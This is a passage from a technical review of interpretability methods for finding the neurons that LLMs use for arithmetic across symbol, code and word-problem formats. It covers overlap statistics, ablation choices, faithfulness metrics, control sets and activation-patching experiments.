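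The gap between the bootstrap figure and the others is puzzling, however, because two bootstrap samples should in theory differ about as much as two new samples of the same size. Part of the explanation may be that the averages cover different tasks, since the researchers didn't paraphrase the subject–verb prompts. Some of the circuits were also very small, with between 3 and 33 connections in one comparison of settings, which makes the index sensitive to single connections. Replacing one connection out of three lowers the index from 1 to 0.5. Overlap between lists of thousands of neurons should fluctuate less, so these figures can't serve as the ceiling for an arithmetic study.

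Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Two lists of equal length with an index of 0.8 share 89% of their components. A study of formats can still use less stable lists if it compares the overlap between formats with the ceiling.

In the 2026 follow-up, Wu and colleagues reduced the instability by changing the scoring method. EAP-IG, which moves all the activations together, multiplies the average gradient by the total change in activation. Their method, CEAP, multiplies each step's gradient by the change in activation during that step:

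$$\text{score} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\bigg|_{k}\,(a_{k+1}-a_k)$$

For example, an activation might rise from 0 to 1 entirely in the first of two steps, with gradients of 0.8 and 0.2. EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average gradient and gives 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, even though the activation doesn't change in the second step. CEAP gives 0.8, the gradient in the step where the activation changes. Across circuits from four separate samples of 1,000 prompts in GPT-2 and Pythia models, CEAP's overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more.

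Even with better scoring, circuits still differed with the wording of the prompt. When Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb prompts in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. Because a task can have endless templates, the researchers doubt that anyone can find one comprehensive circuit for it.

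The result seems to conflict with the high overlap Méloux found for paraphrased prompts, but Méloux's circuits come from averages over whole datasets, which can hide differences between individual prompts. Studies of formats should therefore use several templates in each format. If one story template represents all word problems, a difference between the neuron lists may come from that template rather than from the format. Comparing two templates within the same format also gives another useful ceiling for the overlap between formats, one that includes ordinary variation in wording.

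### Two readings of the overlap curve

Naganna and colleagues plot the three-way Jaccard index against the number of neurons selected per layer. The index peaks at about 50 to 100 neurons, then gradually declines. They argue that if arithmetic relied on a large pool of general-purpose neurons, the overlap would keep rising as more neurons were included. They infer from the peak that the formats share a compact core and that lower-ranked neurons are increasingly specific to one format.

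Noise can produce the same shape without any format-specific neurons. Suppose 60 neurons in a layer of 14,336 have equally strong effects in every format, and the others have no effect. Noise determines the order within each group, but never lifts a neuron with no effect above a strong one. Three lists would then overlap as follows:

| Neurons kept in the layer | Average number in all three lists | Three-way Jaccard index |
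|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 0.05 |
| 60 | 60 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 60 | 0.13 |
| 500 | 60 | 0.05 |

Short lists contain different samples of the 60 strong neurons. Long lists contain all 60, plus many others included because of noise, which differ from list to list. In a real model, effects decline gradually, so the peak would be lower and wider. But the ranks below the core would still be noisier, because noise easily reorders neurons with similar effects.

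The curve supports the idea of a core, since some group of neurons must stand out for the overlap to peak. Han's results also fit the argument about general-purpose neurons, because the overlap between unrelated tasks rose with every wider cutoff. But the claim that the lower-ranked neurons are specific to one format is doubtful.

Plotting the split-half overlap for each format on the same chart would show whether noise or real differences between formats cause the decline in overlap beyond 100 neurons. If two symbol lists agree less and less beyond that point, in the same way as lists from different formats, noise explains the decline. If the symbol lists continue to agree while the formats diverge, the lower-ranked neurons are format-specific. Using more prompts would also test this, because it should reduce a decline caused by noise and move the peak towards longer lists, but would not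 remove real differences between formats.

A more direct test is to take the neurons ranked 101 to 500 for symbols and measure their average effect on new symbol prompts and on new code prompts. Similar averages would be evidence against the format-specific reading. The symbol prompts have to be new because the neurons' effects appear larger than they are on the prompts used to rank them.

### Why the best neurons look better than they are

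If 14,336 neurons have no effect, their average scores will vary by chance, and some will rank near the top. When the errors follow a bell curve, the top 1% average 2.7 standard errors above zero. With a standard error of 0.005, these neurons would appear to have an average effect of 0.013, but on new prompts they would average about zero.

Real effects shrink too, though not to zero. If the true effects and the errors both follow bell curves centred on zero, with standard deviations $\tau$ and $\sigma$, the expected true effect is

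$$\text{observed effect} \times \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

When the two standard deviations are equal, the true effect is on average half the observed one. This overestimate can make a shared neuron look specific to one format. Suppose a neuron has a true effect of 0.010 in both symbols and code, but makes the symbol list partly because its score there happened to be 0.020. Compared with an effect of 0.010 in code, that score makes the neuron seem twice as important for symbols. New symbol prompts would probably give a value close to 0.010 and remove the difference.

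Neuroscientists call this mistake circular analysis, or double dipping, and Kriegeskorte and colleagues warned about it in 2009. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of an experiment in which a group of brain cells shows no overall change. The researchers then divide the cells by their initial activity and find that the quieter cells became significantly more active. But some of those cells were quiet only by chance, so their activity would tend to rise even without any treatment.

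Selection can also determine which components a later analysis finds. *Phase-Amplitude Coupling and Phase Synchronization*, a study of human memory, analysed connections across the whole brain instead of only in the regions with the strongest activity. Those regions were almost absent from the resulting networks, so selecting them first would have led to very different results.

Choosing the cutoff after seeing the results creates a similar bias. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* discusses an early experiment in which the researchers chose the time windows for their analysis after looking at the differences they wanted to test. Reporting an overlap only at the list length where it peaks has the same problem, because noise partly determines where the peak falls. Naganna's group avoids this by showing the whole curve. A test of the peak needs to compare it with the highest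 point of each shuffled curve.

The scoring method also needs to be fixed in advance. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports that disabling neurons selected by gradient times activation had a robust effect on Chinese but not on English. When the researchers selected neurons by activation alone, the effect was significant for each language in seven of nine models. They also looked for neurons that respond most strongly to numbers in the middle of a range. They found none when they selected neurons by linear correlation with the number, but when they selected them by a curved fit and checked it on held-out numbers, up to 43% of the selected neurons were of this type.

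### Repeated operands and related models

Standard errors assume that the prompts are independent, but arithmetic problems often share operands. If 44 appears in 10 of 100 problems, a neuron that responds to 44 may score high in all 10. When the prompts form groups of $m$ and the scores within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the number of independent prompts is effectively

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

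With 100 prompts in groups of 10 and a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the effective sample size is about 18, and the real standard error is 2.3 times as large as the usual formula gives.

It is safer to divide the operands between the two halves than to divide the problems at random, because a random division can put the same operands in both halves and raise the ceiling. A neuron that responds only to the operand 44 will then appear in at most one list, as it should in a study of addition in general. Each half should still cover the full range of sizes, so that a neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 can appear in both lists.

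More prompts make a result more certain for one model, but they don't show that it applies to others. Naganna's three models are all from the Llama-3 series and probably have much in common. If each model were equally likely to show a pattern or its opposite, three independent models would all show the pattern by chance one time in eight. Related models provide even weaker evidence. Han's six models come from four families, and de Varda's 13 come from six. If each family counts as one observation, a pattern would appear in all six of de Varda's families by chance one time in 64. This is cautious because models within a family can differ, but treating all 13 models as independent would overstate the evidence.

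### A short recipe

1. Before scoring any neurons, choose the scoring method, the layers and a few list lengths. Divide the numbers into three groups, each covering the full range, and write separate problems from each group in every format. Use more than one template per format.
2. Make a list for every format from groups 1 and 2. Do the same for an unrelated task with the same kind of answer, such as copying a number.
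3. Calculate four overlaps at each list length: between shuffled lists that keep the same number of neurons per layer, between arithmetic and the unrelated task, between formats, and between the two lists for the same format. Except for the shuffled lists, always compare group 1 with group 2.
4. Report how far the overlap between formats lies from the unrelated-task level towards the ceiling. If unrelated tasks share 9% of their neurons, formats share 30% and the ceiling is 40%, the result is (30 − 9) / (40 − 9), or 68% of the way.
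5. Resample the problems at least 100 times within each group, keeping problems with the same operands together, and report how much the overlaps vary.
6. Measure the shared neurons' effects again on group 3.
7. Repeat the analysis in several model families and report each one separately.

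## Testing whether the shared neurons are needed and enough

An overlap above the chance level shows that the same neurons rank high in several formats. To find out whether the model depends on them, researchers disable groups of neurons and measure how well the model still does the task. A knockout disables only the shared set, to test whether the model needs it. A keep-only test disables all neurons in the region under study except the shared set, to test whether that set is enough.

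The two tests can disagree for the same reasons that noising and denoising can. A set may pass only the keep-only test if other neurons can do the same job, or only the knockout test if it depends on other neurons.

### What replaces a disabled neuron's activation

Disabling a neuron, also called ablating it, means replacing its activation with another value. The usual choices are zero, the neuron's mean over many prompts, and its value on a corrupted prompt. This table shows what each choice does to three invented neurons on the prompt "44 + 22 =":

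| Neuron | Normal value | Zero | Mean over additions and subtractions | Value from "44 − 22 =" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active only for results from 60 to 70 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Equally active on every arithmetic problem | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Positive for plus, negative for minus | 3 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Zero is far outside the second neuron's normal range, so if setting it to zero makes the model worse, the cause may be that later layers are receiving an input unlike any they had in training. Zero is a normal value for the first neuron, but its mean of 1 is not, because it is always at either 10 or 0. A value from a corrupted prompt is normal for each neuron separately, but the mixture of values from two prompts may not be.

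Replacing a neuron's activation with its mean or with its value from a corrupted prompt removes only the information that varies between prompts. The second neuron might make the model produce a number at all, and only zero ablation would reveal that. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows this problem with a tiny transformer that calculates what proportion of the characters so far are x's. A compiler generated the model's weights from a known program, so the researchers knew how it worked. One connection carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Setting the connection to zero destroys that information, but replacing it with its value from another input changes nothing. The connection is therefore part of the correct circuit only under zero ablation.

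The mean also depends on which prompts go into it. Over additions alone, the third neuron's mean is 3, so mean ablation would leave it unchanged. Nikankin and colleagues average over all arithmetic prompts. Naganna and colleagues average over a large set of separate problems, but don't specify whether each average covers one operator or all four.

A corrupted value does more than remove information, because it supports a different answer. Han and colleagues compared the three methods in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They disabled the top 0.1% of neurons for one task and measured the drop in accuracy on other tasks in the same domain, in percentage points:

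| Domain | Corrupted value | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Replacing activations with corrupted values did roughly three to eight times as much damage as replacing them with means, so effect sizes from different methods aren't comparable. Han's group prefers corrupted values because zeros and means can take activations outside their natural range. That doesn't seem to have mattered much here, since setting the same neurons to zero lowered accuracy in other domains by less than one point. Out-of-range activations are a greater concern in keep-only tests, which replace the activations of almost every neuron in a layer.

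### What happened to the shared arithmetic neurons

Naganna's group ran both tests with mean ablation on the 100 test problems for each operator and format. In the keep-only test, they ablated every MLP neuron from layer 16 onward except the shared ones, at every token position, and left the attention heads and earlier layers intact. In the knockout test, they ablated only the shared neurons. As controls, they repeated both tests with random sets of neurons of the same size.

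For addition and subtraction in Llama-3-8B, the keep-only scores approached those of the intact model when about 100 to 500 neurons per layer were kept. The scores for multiplication and division rose more gradually. Keeping the shared neurons gave higher scores than keeping random ones for every operator and format. Knocking out the shared neurons quickly lowered the scores, while knocking out random neurons had little effect. The two smaller Llama models showed the same general pattern.

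The figure of 500 neurons per layer is puzzling because the paper also says the researchers kept only the top 200 after exact patching, and it doesn't explain how they ranked the rest. Exact patching covered 2,000 neurons per layer, so they probably continued down that ranking. If they used attribution scores beyond the top 200, the larger sets would combine two different rankings. The group's published code should show which method they used.

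These numbers also appear to be the length of each format's list, not the size of the shared set. If the lists contain 200 neurons per layer, the 784 shared neurons for addition average only 49 per layer, or 0.3% of the layer. A study should report both sizes, since a reader who takes 200 as the size of the shared set would overestimate it fourfold.

### What the faithfulness score leaves out

Naganna's group measures performance with the normalized logit, which is the logit of the right answer divided by the largest logit of any token:

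$$\text{nl} = \frac{\text{logit of the right answer}}{\text{largest logit}}$$

Faithfulness is the share of the gap between a fully ablated model and the intact model that the retained set recovers:

$$F = \frac{\text{nl}_{\text{set}} - \text{nl}_{\text{ablated}}}{\text{nl}_{\text{intact}} - \text{nl}_{\text{ablated}}}$$

The intact model's normalized logit is 1, because it answers all of these problems correctly. The researchers set the zero point by ablating every attention head and every MLP neuron. But the keep-only test ablates only late MLP neurons, so even when none of those are kept, the model can still use all its attention heads and 16 intact layers.

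Suppose the normalized logit is 0.20 with everything ablated and 0.60 with only the late MLPs ablated (invented figures). An empty set then has a faithfulness of (0.60 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20), or 0.50. If the shared set raises the normalized logit to 0.96, its faithfulness is 0.95, but half of the total would be there without it. Its share of what the late MLPs contribute is

$$\frac{F(k) - F(0)}{1 - F(0)} = \frac{0.95 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.90$$

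where $k$ is the number of neurons per layer and $F(0)$ is the score of the empty set. Researchers should always report $F(0)$, which takes one extra run per prompt. The same run shows how far a knockout could lower the score if it disabled the whole region. If knocking out the shared set lowers faithfulness from 1 to 0.65, and disabling all the late MLPs lowers it to 0.50, the shared neurons account for 70% of the possible loss.

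The paper's text doesn't give $F(0)$. Most neurons contribute little, so a small random set should score about the same as an empty one, and the random controls therefore give an approximate value. The finding that shared neurons outperform random ones still holds, but a faithfulness of 0.95 would not mean that the shared neurons supply 95% of the model's arithmetic.

Another weakness is that the normalized logit can change when the model's predictions don't. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If the right answer has a logit of 9 and the largest logit is 10, the normalized logit is 0.90. Adding 90 to every logit raises it to 99/100, or 0.99, but the right answer is still about 37% as probable as the model's first choice. A neuron that raises all logits equally can improve the score without making the right answer any more likely.

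The formula for faithfulness removes only part of this problem. Let $m$ be the largest logit and $d$ the amount by which the right answer falls short of it. Since the intact model scores 1, for a single prompt

$$1 - F = \frac{d_{\text{set}}}{d_{\text{ablated}}} \times \frac{m_{\text{ablated}}}{m_{\text{set}}}$$

Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the first fraction, which depends only on differences between logits, but it does change the second unless the largest logit is the same in both runs. For example, suppose the right answer's logit and the largest logit are 18 and 20 with the shared set, and 2 and 10 with everything ablated. Faithfulness is then 0.875. Adding 90 to every logit lowers it to 0.77, although every probability stays the same.

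In this example the model also gives the wrong answer, because another token's logit is higher by 2. A set of neurons can therefore have a high faithfulness score and low accuracy. The score can also fail to reveal the opposite problem, where a set favours the right answer more strongly than the intact model does. The normalized logit can't exceed 1 as long as the largest logit is positive, so such a set looks the same as one that reproduces the model exactly.

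Scores based on logit differences have no such ceiling. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for one circuit and 0.07 for another. A score far above 1 may mean that the set leaves out components that make the right answer less likely. A study of shared neurons could report accuracy and the logit difference along with the normalized logit.

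The score also depends on whether averaging comes before or after dividing. Suppose the intact model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.1, and those with the retained set are 3.0 and 0.4. Averaging first gives 3.4 / 4.1, or 83%. Dividing first gives 75% and 400%, which average about 238%. Miller and colleagues found this effect in the GPT-2 small circuit for completing a sentence with the right name. The circuit's original evaluation averaged first and gave a score of 87%, but some scores on single prompts were in the tens of thousands of percent.

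Miller's group also varied the ablation method. Ablating with corrupted values gave lower scores than ablating with means, and ablating at every token position gave lower scores than ablating only at positions outside the circuit. Ablating connections gave higher scores than ablating whole components. With some combinations of these choices, the same circuit scored above 100% or below 0%. The group recommends testing a circuit at the level at which it was defined. By that standard, Naganna's keep-only test is stricter than it needs to be, because Naganna's group ranked neurons only at the last position but ablated all the neurons outside the kept set at every position.

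### What "sufficient" means here

Naganna and colleagues conclude that the shared neurons are "necessary and sufficient" for arithmetic within the late-layer MLPs. Their evidence supports a narrower claim than "sufficient" may suggest. On problems the model already solves, the right answer's logit stays close to the largest logit when averages replace the activations of the other late-layer MLP neurons, while the shared neurons and the rest of the model run normally.

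Much of the computation happens outside the shared neurons. Attention heads bring the operands and the operator to the last position, and the first 16 layers process the problem before the shared neurons receive it. The heads in layers 16 to 31 also carry information about the problem past the ablated neurons. Nikankin's earlier keep-only test was stricter in this respect, because it also ablated attention heads outside the circuit. Nikankin's group found that about 200 neurons per layer were enough for high faithfulness on symbolic problems in Llama-3-8B.

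The knockout shows that the model gets worse without the shared neurons, but not that every neuron in the set is necessary. Losing a few of them might account for most of the drop in performance. Knocking out the set in parts, starting with the neurons that have the smallest effects, would show how many the model doesn't need.

### Stronger control sets

A random set is easy to beat, because researchers select the shared neurons for their effects and most other neurons have almost none. Other controls can rule out more of the alternative explanations. From weakest to strongest, they are:

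1. Random neurons from the tested region. If the shared set does more damage, the cause isn't simply the number of disabled neurons.
2. Random neurons with the same number in each layer. This rules out an effect of depth, since a neuron in an earlier layer can affect more of the layers that follow.
3. Neurons matched on activation size. Their knockout tests whether any equally large disturbance would do the same damage. A better match uses the change in activation multiplied by the length of the neuron's output vector, because that is how much the residual stream changes.
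4. Equally ranked neurons specific to one format, such as neurons on the symbol list but not on the others. This tests whether being shared matters beyond ranking high. The two sets should do similar damage to symbolic problems, but the shared set should do much more damage to code and word problems.
5. The top neurons of an unrelated task with the same kind of answer, such as copying a number. This tests whether the shared neurons are merely the ones that the model needs to produce any number.

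For the fourth control, the researcher should compare neurons with similar effects on symbolic problems, because a neuron on all three lists probably has a larger effect than one that barely makes a single list. If disabling the symbol-only neurons hurts performance on code problems as much as disabling the shared neurons does, the symbol-only neurons are not specific to symbols.

The last control works best when run in both directions. Disabling the arithmetic neurons should damage arithmetic more than copying, and disabling the copying neurons should do the reverse. If each set damages both tasks equally, the shared arithmetic neurons may have a more general role.

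Naganna's group reports only random sets of the same size, and doesn't say whether they are also matched by layer. The results rule out that disabling any few hundred neurons would have the same effect, but leave the other explanations open. The group's shared sets for the four operators would allow a further test. Nikankin and colleagues found that roughly 45% of each operator's important neurons were unique to it, so disabling the division set should damage addition less than disabling the addition set does.

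### Whether the damage is specific

Han and colleagues tested specificity on all 2,070 ordered pairs of their 46 tasks. For each pair, they took the top 0.1% of neurons for the first task, gave the model the second task, and replaced those neurons' activations with the values from the second task's corrupted prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not. The pattern held in all six models.

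| Source of the disabled neurons | Drop in the same domain | Drop in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The average of 25.9, like the average overlap, mostly reflects formal reasoning. Giving the four domains equal weight lowers it to about 19, which is still far above the drops in other domains. The difference was not statistically significant for social reasoning alone (p = 0.074).

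Larger sets of neurons were less domain-specific. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, disabling the top 0.05% of neurons lowered accuracy by 15.0 points within domains and 1.2 points across domains, a ratio of about 13. With the top 5%, the drops were 43.0 and 16.6 points, a ratio of 2.6. A set large enough to pass a keep-only test may therefore include many neurons that other tasks need. Naganna's group would have to measure the damage to other tasks at each set size to find out whether this happens with arithmetic.

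Han's result makes it unlikely that high-ranking neurons are essential to everything the model does. It is weaker evidence that the arithmetic neurons are specific to arithmetic, because most tasks outside formal reasoning have words as answers. Disabling neurons that help produce numbers could do little damage on those tasks, even if the neurons did no calculation.

The same experiment could test whether formats share neurons that the model needs. Han's tasks include addition and subtraction in symbols and in English words. If disabling the neurons found with one format reduces accuracy on the other much more than on logic or code, the two formats depend on shared neurons that do more than support formal reasoning in general.

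### Formal tests of a set

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed statistical tests for deciding how much better than a control a set has to be. They designed the tests for circuits of connections, but most can be adapted to sets of neurons.

Two of the tests compare the candidate with many random sets. The sufficiency test measures how often the candidate reproduces the model's behaviour better than a random set does. The partial necessity test measures how often knocking out the candidate does more damage than knocking out a random set. Shi's group used 100 random circuits and tested whether the candidate would win at least 90% of such comparisons. Showing this at the 5% significance level requires at least 96 wins out of 100. With 29 random sets, the candidate would have to win every comparison, and a single random set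 is too few to support the claim.

Three other tests set a much higher standard:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the retained set should be about as likely to outperform the full model as to do worse. A set that is slightly worse on every prompt fails, even if its faithfulness is 0.99.
- Independence: after a knockout, the damaged model's scores should be unrelated to the intact model's scores on the same prompts. If the damaged model still does better on the problems that the intact model finds easy, some of the relevant information remains.
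- Minimality: removing any part of the set should matter more than removing a random part that the researcher has added to it.

Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six published circuits. The two from compiled transformers with known programs passed all three strict tests. The other four came from trained models. One that continues repeated sequences passed the independence and minimality tests, and one that completes Python documentation passed only minimality. The GPT-2 small circuits for completing names and for choosing a later year passed none of the three, yet both were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. About half of the connections in the later-year circuit and about 20% of those in the name circuit could be removed without loss of faithfulness.

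Surprisingly, in knockout tests of both GPT-2 circuits, replacing only the circuit's activations with corrupted values did more damage than replacing the whole model's activations. This may be because a full replacement makes the model process the corrupted prompt normally, while a partial one leaves components that work against the right answer active without the ones that usually outweigh them. The effect disappeared with zero ablation. Shi's group concluded that a knockout alone isn't enough to judge a circuit, especially with corrupted values.

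A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when the researcher finds no significant departure from the ideal, so even a poor circuit may pass if there are too few prompts. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often this happens. Anyone who uses these tests on 100 arithmetic problems should first check that the tests reject a set of neurons known to be incomplete, such as the shared set with half of its strongest neurons removed.

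The MIB benchmark, which provides common tasks and measures, and the search for hidden backups by Gong's group have since addressed some of these problems. But the 2026 studies of neurons still use different methods. Naganna's group replaces activations with means and measures normalized logits, while Han's group replaces them with corrupted values and measures accuracy. Neither group applies Shi's tests. Running both kinds of ablation on the same shared set, and measuring accuracy at every set size including zero, would show how much of Naganna's result depends on the method.

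## Explaining why a model fails in one format

The keep-only and knockout tests cover problems that the model solves, so they can't explain its failures. To study those, Naganna's group finds a problem that the model solves in one format (the donor) and fails in another (the target). They rerun the target prompt with the shared neurons set to their activations from the donor run, and check whether the model now gives the right answer.

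### Copying activations from a successful run

As an invented example, suppose Llama-3-8B solves 23 × 4 when it is written in Python but answers 82 when it is written in symbols. The researcher records the shared neurons' activations at the last position of the Python prompt and copies them to the last position of the symbolic prompt. The rest of the model runs as usual.

Naganna and colleagues tested up to 600 such problems for each operator and transfer direction. They planned three versions of the experiment:

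- Matched: the donor and the target have the same operands.
- Mismatched: the donor has different operands.
- Random: the researchers patch an equal number of randomly chosen neurons.

The table shows how many failures in symbols the matched transfers corrected in Llama-3-8B:

| Operator | From code to symbols | From word problems to symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | Over 97% | Over 97% |
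| Multiplication | 80–85% | 80–85% |
| Division | Varied, and fell as the set grew | About 90% |

The figures for addition and subtraction are for about 50 neurons per layer. As in the keep-only test, this number is probably the length of each format's list, in which case the researchers copied fewer than 50 neurons per layer. Copying random neurons corrected almost no errors. The transfers also substantially improved accuracy in the two smaller Llama models.

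Naganna and colleagues suggest that, for division, the larger shared sets include neurons with code-specific activation patterns, which interfere with the answer when the problem is written in symbols. If so, a neuron can be on every format's list even though the model needs it to activate differently in each.

The random control is as weak here as in the knockout test. A better comparison would copy equally high-ranking neurons that are on the code list but not on the other lists. If these corrected as many failures, it wouldn't matter whether the neurons were shared.

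Knowing how badly the model failed would also help. If 82 leads 92 by only 0.2 in logits, a small change corrects the answer, while a lead of 5 requires a much larger one. A correction rate combines both cases, so the researcher should report it separately for narrow and wide failures.

### Repairing a calculation or delivering its answer

Naganna and colleagues conclude that most failures come from the wrong activations in a shared set of neurons, not from using different neurons. The transfers show that a small set of late neurons can change the answer, and that activations from code or word problems work when transferred to problems written in symbols, but they don't show where the failure began.

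The patched neurons are in layer 16 and above, and from layer 19 the group could decode the answer from the residual stream with probes more than half the time. Nikankin and colleagues found that arithmetic neurons promote particular answers, so copying the activations of many such neurons from a run that ends in 92 may simply raise the logit of 92. This would correct the answer whether the failed run had misread the 23, chosen the wrong operation or multiplied incorrectly. In the extreme case, copying the donor's whole residual stream after the last layer would correct every failure, because the model computes the logits from that vector alone.

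An error early in the model's computation also changes the activations of later neurons that depend on it. The shared neurons could have the wrong values even if the error came from an attention head that the model uses only for symbols. In that case, both explanations the study compares would be partly right.

A mismatched donor can show what the patch carries. Suppose the target is still the failed symbolic prompt for 23 × 4, but the activations come from a Python prompt for 31 × 5, which the model solves. The model's new answer suggests what the patch did:

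| Answer after the patch | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 155 | The patch delivered the donor's answer |
| 92 | The patch carried something general, such as the operation, and the model applied it to its own operands |
| 82 | The patch carried too little to change the answer |
| Another number | The patch mixed information from the two problems |

If the model usually answers 155, the high correction rates with matched donors are what we would expect from neurons that carry a finished or nearly finished answer. The patch would have bypassed the failed calculation instead of repairing it.

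Naganna and colleagues define the mismatched control, but their text and captions give results only for matched donors and random neurons. They measure how often the model gives the target's right answer, so 155 and 82 would both count as failed corrections. A researcher running the mismatched control would instead need to measure how often the model gives the donor's answer.

Another useful donor has different operands but the same answer, such as 46 × 2 in Python. If it corrects the model's answer to 23 × 4 as often as the matched donor does, the patch probably carries the answer and not the details of the calculation.

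A related experiment suggests what mismatched donors would do. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, copied the state at the last position from one word problem to another in an instruction-tuned Llama-3 8B, one layer at a time. In their example, the donor requires 5 + 3 and the target requires 11 − 7. The effect depended on the layer:

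1. At layers 13 and 14, the patch raised the probability of 18, which is the answer to neither problem. The patch had moved the addition, and the model applied it to the target's own numbers, 11 and 7.
2. At layers 15 and 16, the donor's numbers began to arrive. The probability of 18 fell and that of 8, the donor's answer, kept rising.
3. By layer 18, the model strongly favoured 8.

Naganna's patches start at layer 16, so a mismatched donor would probably make the model give the donor's answer. This is only a prediction, because Cheng and colleagues copied a layer's whole state, while Naganna's group copied selected neurons in many layers.

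Experiments on attention heads also show that a successful repair can be misleading. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied problems about clock times in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Disabling a set of five heads damaged the model's answers, and restoring the leading head's normal activation at the prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage from disabling that head. Copying the head's activation from an addition prompt (the donor) into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the donor's answer by 1.209. But using a donor that also required subtraction raised it by 1.338, so the patch was not transferring addition specifically.

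Quirke ran the full set of controls on about eight of 15 combinations of model and task, and found no head that cleanly transferred a computation. Neurons may behave differently from heads, but the controls would still suit Naganna's experiment, especially because they include donors with the same answer and donors with the same operation.

### Finding where a failure begins

Cheng's layer-by-layer method could also locate a failure. For each failed problem, the researcher copies the donor's state at the last position, one layer at a time, and records the earliest layer at which the model gives the right answer. Copying the state at a late layer will nearly always correct the answer, so only the earliest such layer is informative.

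If copying layer 14 from the successful run corrects 23 × 4 in symbols, the model probably had the operation wrong, because in Cheng's experiments the operands had not yet reached the last position at that layer. If only copying layer 16 or later works, the model probably had trouble retrieving the operands. The patch gives later layers the same input at the last position as in the successful run, apart from what attention brings from earlier positions, so a patch that fails at layer 14 but works at layer 16 suggests that the missing information arrives between those layers.

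The researcher can test the operands directly by copying their representations at earlier positions. If 23 is a single token in both formats, the researcher can replace its vector in the symbolic run with the one from an early or middle layer of the Python run. A corrected answer would suggest that the model had represented the number badly in symbols. As a control, the researcher copies the vector for 31 instead. If the patch works as intended, the model should answer 124, which is 31 × 4. Neither original run would give that answer, so the model must have calculated it after the patch.

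In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) studied a version of Llama-3.1-8B that called 9.11 larger than 9.8 in a question-and-answer format but answered correctly in a simpler one. The two runs visibly diverged at layer 25, but copying the full state between formats at or near that layer produced gibberish. Copying only the attention output at layer 10 corrected the answer in all 1,000 trials.

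However, the 1,000 trials are weak evidence. Sandoval ran the model without random sampling, so repeating a prompt should give the same answer each time. Only two of the five pairs of numbers caused the error in the question-and-answer format, and the transfer corrected it for only one of those two. The case is most useful as a warning that the layer where an error becomes visible may be far from the layer where a patch can correct it.

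Comparing text and images is another way to locate a failure. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) gave three models the same tasks, including sums, as text and as images. They divided each prompt into the data, the question and the last position, and found the important attention heads and neurons for each part.

The researchers then swapped the set for one part of the prompt with the corresponding set from the other format, and measured faithfulness with a keep-only test. Swapping the sets for the question or the last position lowered faithfulness only slightly, although their chance-adjusted Jaccard indices averaged only 0.12 and 0.38. Swapping the sets for the data lowered faithfulness to the level of random sets. The main difference between formats was therefore in how the models processed the text or image before using it to answer.

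The representations of image data came to resemble those of text only in later layers. The researchers copied these later representations back into earlier layers and ran the models again. Accuracy on images rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, which closed about 32% of the gap with text. They chose the best-performing layers for each case, so selection may explain part of the improvement. But the same procedure helped text prompts less in about 79% of cases, which suggests that extra processing alone doesn't explain the gain on images.

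*Process then Retrieve* (2026), a later study, questions whether image representations become usable too late. Copying early image representations straight into the final layers of Qwen2-VL left the model's predictions almost unchanged, so the representations seem to be usable early on. Doing the same with text badly damaged the predictions. Finding which positions cause a failure may therefore be easier than explaining what is wrong with the representations there.

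For arithmetic, the equivalent would be to score neurons separately at the operands, the operator and the last position. This matters most for word problems, where the model has to work out which operation the story requires. Llama-3-8B failed 35% of the multiplication word problems, compared with 25% of the same problems in symbols and 3% in code. But Naganna and colleagues report correction rates for this model only on failures in symbols, so their results don't show whether the shared neurons can correct errors caused by misreading the story.

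One simple test that doesn't need patching is to ask the model to write the expression for a word problem instead of calculating its result, as Cheng and colleagues did. Without written-out reasoning, the Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models made fewer errors writing expressions than calculating their values. If a model correctly writes "23 × 4" but gives the wrong number when asked for the answer, it can convert the story into arithmetic, so the calculation is a more likely cause of the error. But the prompts differ, so the model may not form the same expression internally when it answers directly.

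### Predicting success from the digit neurons

Instead of trying to correct failures, de Varda and colleagues test whether they can predict them. They take the top 1% of neurons for digits as a reference set, $S$. For each problem in words, they add up the attribution scores of the neurons in this set:

$$\text{loading}_j = \sum_{i \in S} \text{attrib}_{i,j}$$

Here $\text{attrib}_{i,j}$ is the score of neuron $i$ on problem $j$. If the effects are additive, a loading of 0.30 means that patching the digit neurons would restore about 30% of the model's preference for its original answer over its answer to the sign-flipped problem.

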